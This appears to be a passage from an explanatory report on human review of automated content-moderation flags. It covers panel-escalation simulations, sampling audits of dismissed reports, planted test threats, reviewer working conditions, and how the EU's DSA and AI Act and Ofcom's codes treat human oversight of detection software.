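The researchers simulated sending only some comments to a panel. They took comments that five people had already rated for toxicity and picked one rating at random as the first decision. For comments sent to a panel, they added a second rating, and a third if needed. Sending about 30% of comments to a panel matched the majority of all five raters almost as often as sending every comment did. On a smaller and more realistic set, where 34 paid workers applied a real group's rule against rudeness, a similar result required sending about 60%.

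The best method was to call a panel when the first reviewer's decision went against the majority view the model predicted. Choosing the most controversial comments for panel review did little for consistency, because when opinion is evenly divided, another vote is almost as likely to be in the minority as in the majority.

In Gaggle's two-level review, the second reviewer reads only what the first escalates. Venire's successful method has an advantage for flags because a dismissal would also get a second look if the model predicted that most reviewers would escalate the item. However, the simulation measured agreement with a majority, not accuracy. If all the reviewers see only the line about killing Jonah, a panel of three will probably make the same mistake as one reviewer.

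Koshy and colleagues first interviewed eight volunteers, who mostly liked the idea of panels, but five worried about the extra work. One, who had a full-time job and a child, said consensus was "not always worth the bang for the buck". Three thought panels would take too long, and one pointed out that a post no longer matters after three days.

The worry about workload is reasonable. Each panel needs one or two extra votes, so sending 30% of items to panels increases the number of reviews by 30% to 60%, and sending 60% increases it by 60% to 120%. If a company with Gaggle's old quota sent 30% of items to panels without hiring anyone, its reviewers would have about 7.5 to 9 seconds per item instead of 12. The errors caused by haste could then outweigh the benefit of the panels.

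Six volunteers later tried Venire on real comments, though not in a live queue. All six started panels when they were unsure. Several also used the model to decide when a panel was unnecessary, and one said that if they were unsure and its prediction seemed certain, they would probably follow it. The model's predictions were right for 75% of the comments. The researchers found little sign that the model swayed people's votes, but they relied on people's accounts of their own thinking, and automation bias can affect people without their noticing.

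### Checking what reviewers dismissed

If software chooses which items a panel reviews, the panel can't find mistakes that the reviewer and the software both made. To find those, a company has to reread a random sample of dismissed items, regardless of how the software scored them.

Suppose a company's reviewers handle a million flags a year, of which 1% are real, and two careful reviewers in a row forward 81% of the real cases. The other 1,900 real cases are among about 989,000 dismissals. The table shows how accurately the company could estimate the number of real cases dismissed by rereading a sample of the dismissals, if the people who reread it make no mistakes.

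| Dismissals reread | Real cases found, on average | Likely error in the estimate | Hours, at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | Too large to be useful | 33 |
| 8,000 | 15 | 50% either way | 267 |
| 32,000 | 61 | 25% either way | 1,067 |
| 200,000 | 384 | 10% either way | 6,667 |

A small sample can be worse than no sample if it falsely reassures people. Finding no real cases in a sample of 1,000 is compatible with almost 3,000 missed cases a year. About one in seven samples of this size would contain none, and a manager might wrongly conclude that reviewers miss nothing. A company that wants separate figures for each language or type of threat needs a large enough sample for each one.

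The company can audit fewer dismissals if it uses the classifier's scores to choose its sample. If the tenth of dismissals that the classifier scores as most suspicious contains 70% of the missed cases, the company could take a third of its sample from that tenth and the rest from the others. It would then need about 20,000 dismissals instead of 32,000 for the same precision. It should still sample the dismissals with lower scores, because they contain the threats that both the software and the reviewers missed.

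Planting known threats in the queue takes much less work than rereading dismissals. By planting about 400, a company could estimate that reviewers miss between 15% and 23% of them, which is roughly what it would learn about real cases from rereading 32,000 dismissals. But the result applies only to threats like the planted ones, and writers will find it easier to invent a blunt threat than a conversation that slowly turns into grooming. Reviewers must also be unable to tell the planted items from real ones, and the company has to stop the planted items before they reach a principal.

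Airports already plant test cases during ordinary work. Some X-ray machines insert a picture of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then show the screener whether they caught it. The hospital experiment that added known cancers to routine mammograms used the same method.

Outsiders can do a similar audit where posts are public. *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) cites research which found that Reddit's volunteer moderators removed only about one in ten antisocial comments. This isn't their error rate, because the figure includes comments that nobody had flagged and some groups may allow rude remarks. But it suggests how much a platform could miss by studying only the comments it removes. Nobody outside a school monitoring company could audit private messages this way.

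### What reviewers and their unions ask for

Reviewers now have a global trade union alliance, but the changes they have sought are mostly about health and fair treatment. In TBIJ's *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (2025), a reporter whose team spoke to around 100 reviewers and other safety workers in 12 countries proposes higher pay, consistent mental health care and the right to form a union without retaliation. The reporter also proposes that companies explain their targets and let reviewers challenge them.

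TBIJ gives no evidence that any of these changes would make decisions more accurate. It doesn't need to, since people can deserve decent pay whether or not it improves their work. But a platform or school district that wants fewer missed cases has to rely on indirect evidence. That evidence is strongest for longer review times, because patent examiners and volunteers judging headlines both did worse with less time. It is weaker for higher pay, since bonuses improved some kinds of work and not others.

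Letting reviewers challenge a target could also help because a reviewer with a queue of ambiguous chats knows that they take longer to review than nudity, while a manager who sees only the hourly count may not. Many of the reviewers TBIJ interviewed thought their targets were attainable, while others found them unsustainable, depending on the company and the team. A company could test this change by letting some teams set their own quotas and planting the same threats in every team's queue.

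### European rules on appeals and staff

The EU's Digital Services Act has few rules on how reviewers should work. Article 42 requires very large platforms to report how many reviewers they have for each official EU language, along with the reviewers' qualifications, training and support. It sets no minimum for any of these, so a platform that gave its reviewers two hours of training would comply if it reported this.

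The rules on appeals are stricter. Article 20 lets users complain about a platform's decision. The text, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires suitably qualified staff to supervise the outcome of the complaint and bars platforms from deciding it by software alone.

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that this doesn't require a person to read every complaint, though it seems to. They say "supervision" can mean overseeing the system as a whole, and the Act's preamble refers to human review of complaint "systems", not of complaints. They also think reading every complaint would be a bad idea because overworked reviewers would mostly approve what the software had done. They would prefer a smaller, better-paid staff of experts who study representative samples of decisions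 and use them to correct the software. They think people who lose their whole account should usually still be able to reach a person.

Part of their argument is that there are too many decisions for people to review. YouTube alone removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. But users contest only a small share of decisions. EU users made 165 million complaints over two years, and spending a minute on each would take about 800 full-time reviewers across all platforms. Platforms could afford that, but a minute is not much longer than the quick glance that Griffin and Stallman object to. Spending five minutes on each would take about 4,000 reviewers, more than TikTok's whole EU review staff.

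Sampling and individual appeals also find different mistakes. A sample can uncover an error that nobody complained about, but it doesn't help people whose posts are not in it. Appeals can reveal missed cases, because Article 20 covers decisions to leave content up. Someone who reports a threat can complain if the platform dismisses the report. But if software flagged the threat and a reviewer dismissed the flag, there may be nobody who knows enough to complain.

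### Ofcom's targets for speed and accuracy

The *Draft illegal content codes of practice for user to user services*, published in December 2024 by Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, recommends that large or multi-risk services set targets for both the speed and accuracy of review, and balance the two. Services should have enough resources to meet those targets, allowing for sudden surges in demand and the languages their British users need. They should train paid reviewers and give volunteers written materials instead. They should also fill any gaps in reviewers' understanding of particular kinds of harm.

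This is close to what the theory of measured and unmeasured work recommends, which is that a company that counts speed should also measure care. But the code doesn't specify how to measure accuracy. If accuracy means the overall share of correct decisions, a reviewer could meet the target by dismissing every flag. The code also sets no minimum hours of training and no maximum quota, so a company could keep a 12-second target if it could justify the balance.

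Under the code, people should review "an appropriate proportion" of the suspected child sexual abuse images that software has matched to known ones, starting with the matches most likely to be wrong. The company should record how many items its reviewers checked and how many were false positives. This would help protect innocent users from being reported to the police. The code has no similar provision for recording actual abuse images that reviewers dismissed by mistake.

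In November 2026 Ofcom decided to recommend more automated detection. Its *Statement* (2026) recommends that some services use software to find abuse images nobody has identified before, and match files against known terrorist content. These measures still have to go through Parliament. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists the drafts, including a separate new code on detecting unknown content. Ofcom also plans to consult in spring 2027 on detecting a wider range of harms.

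Software that recognises new images makes more doubtful matches than software that looks for copies, so these measures could give reviewers many more hard decisions. The *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice* again ask for human review of "an appropriate proportion" of hash matches, which depends partly on how reliable quality checks have shown the company's software to be. A company whose software does badly in these checks could therefore have to review more matches, which gives it a reason to improve the software but also to check it less thoroughly.

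### What the EU AI Act covers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them properly. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and ignore or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The OpenAI investigators who reportedly wanted to call the police may have had the competence and training but lacked the authority.

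Most software that flags content is probably not high-risk under the Act, because the list of high-risk uses doesn't include content review. In education, the list covers systems that decide admissions, grade students or watch for cheating during tests, so a tool that scans ordinary messages for threats would not obviously count. In policing, it includes tools that judge the reliability of evidence or profile suspects, but a platform's classifier doesn't become a police tool just because the police receive its reports.

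The Act does cover software that evaluates workers or assigns them tasks based on their behaviour. So a system that scored reviewers in Barcelona and helped decide whose contracts to renew could need human oversight, even if the classifier those reviewers checked did not.

When software identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, the Act forbids anyone to act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for the police and border control. Lawmakers chose this hierarchy because they were more worried about false alarms than about missed cases.

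None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Can a human check make a bad tool acceptable?

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it called human oversight and other safeguards "strictly necessary" to reduce the risks of AI. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policies that rely on such oversight and concludes that they may do more harm than good. In the research it reviews, people mostly failed to catch an algorithm's mistakes, often overruled it when it was right, and kept trusting it too much even after training. Requiring a human check therefore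 reassures the public without making the tool much safer, and lets agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have to reject.

Green argues that if an algorithm is so unreliable that people must constantly override it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. By that standard, it seems that no school should buy a classifier if over 97% of what it flags is harmless.

Green also argues that human oversight shifts the blame. After a faulty face match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted the software was wrong 96% of the time. A contract reviewer with 12 seconds per item would be just as easy to blame for a missed threat, even though someone else set the quota.

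Green's evidence may apply less to content review, because much of it comes from tools that predict something about a person, such as whether a defendant will offend again. Those tools often predict better than the people who are supposed to correct them. A content reviewer can often see something that the classifier ignored, such as the chess tournament, and the figures from Gaggle and Lawrence suggest that reviewers remove most false alarms. Low precision is also a poor reason to reject a classifier if harmful items are rare and checking a flag takes little time.

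The reply is weaker for missed cases, because a company that never rereads dismissals can't show that its reviewers catch the threats the software flags. Green accepts that better design might improve human oversight but says it is an open question by how much. Green considers it promising to have people decide before they see the algorithm's advice. Reviewers can't fully do that, since they know the software flagged every item in their queue, but the company could hide the suggested category.

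Another answer, from Verfassungsblog's article, is to be clear about what the human check is for. The article draws on six purposes listed by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price, including correcting errors, explaining decisions, protecting people's dignity and preserving jobs. A quick look by an exhausted reviewer does little to protect anyone's dignity, but it may still catch obvious errors, and a company can measure whether it does.

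Green would make public agencies produce that evidence before they start using a tool. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show that the proposed human oversight works, and could not go ahead until the public had reviewed and approved the plan. A district would at least have to ask the company what share of threats its reviewers miss. A vote can't measure that share, though, and a frightened community might approve a bad system. Lawrence replaced Gaggle without a school board vote.
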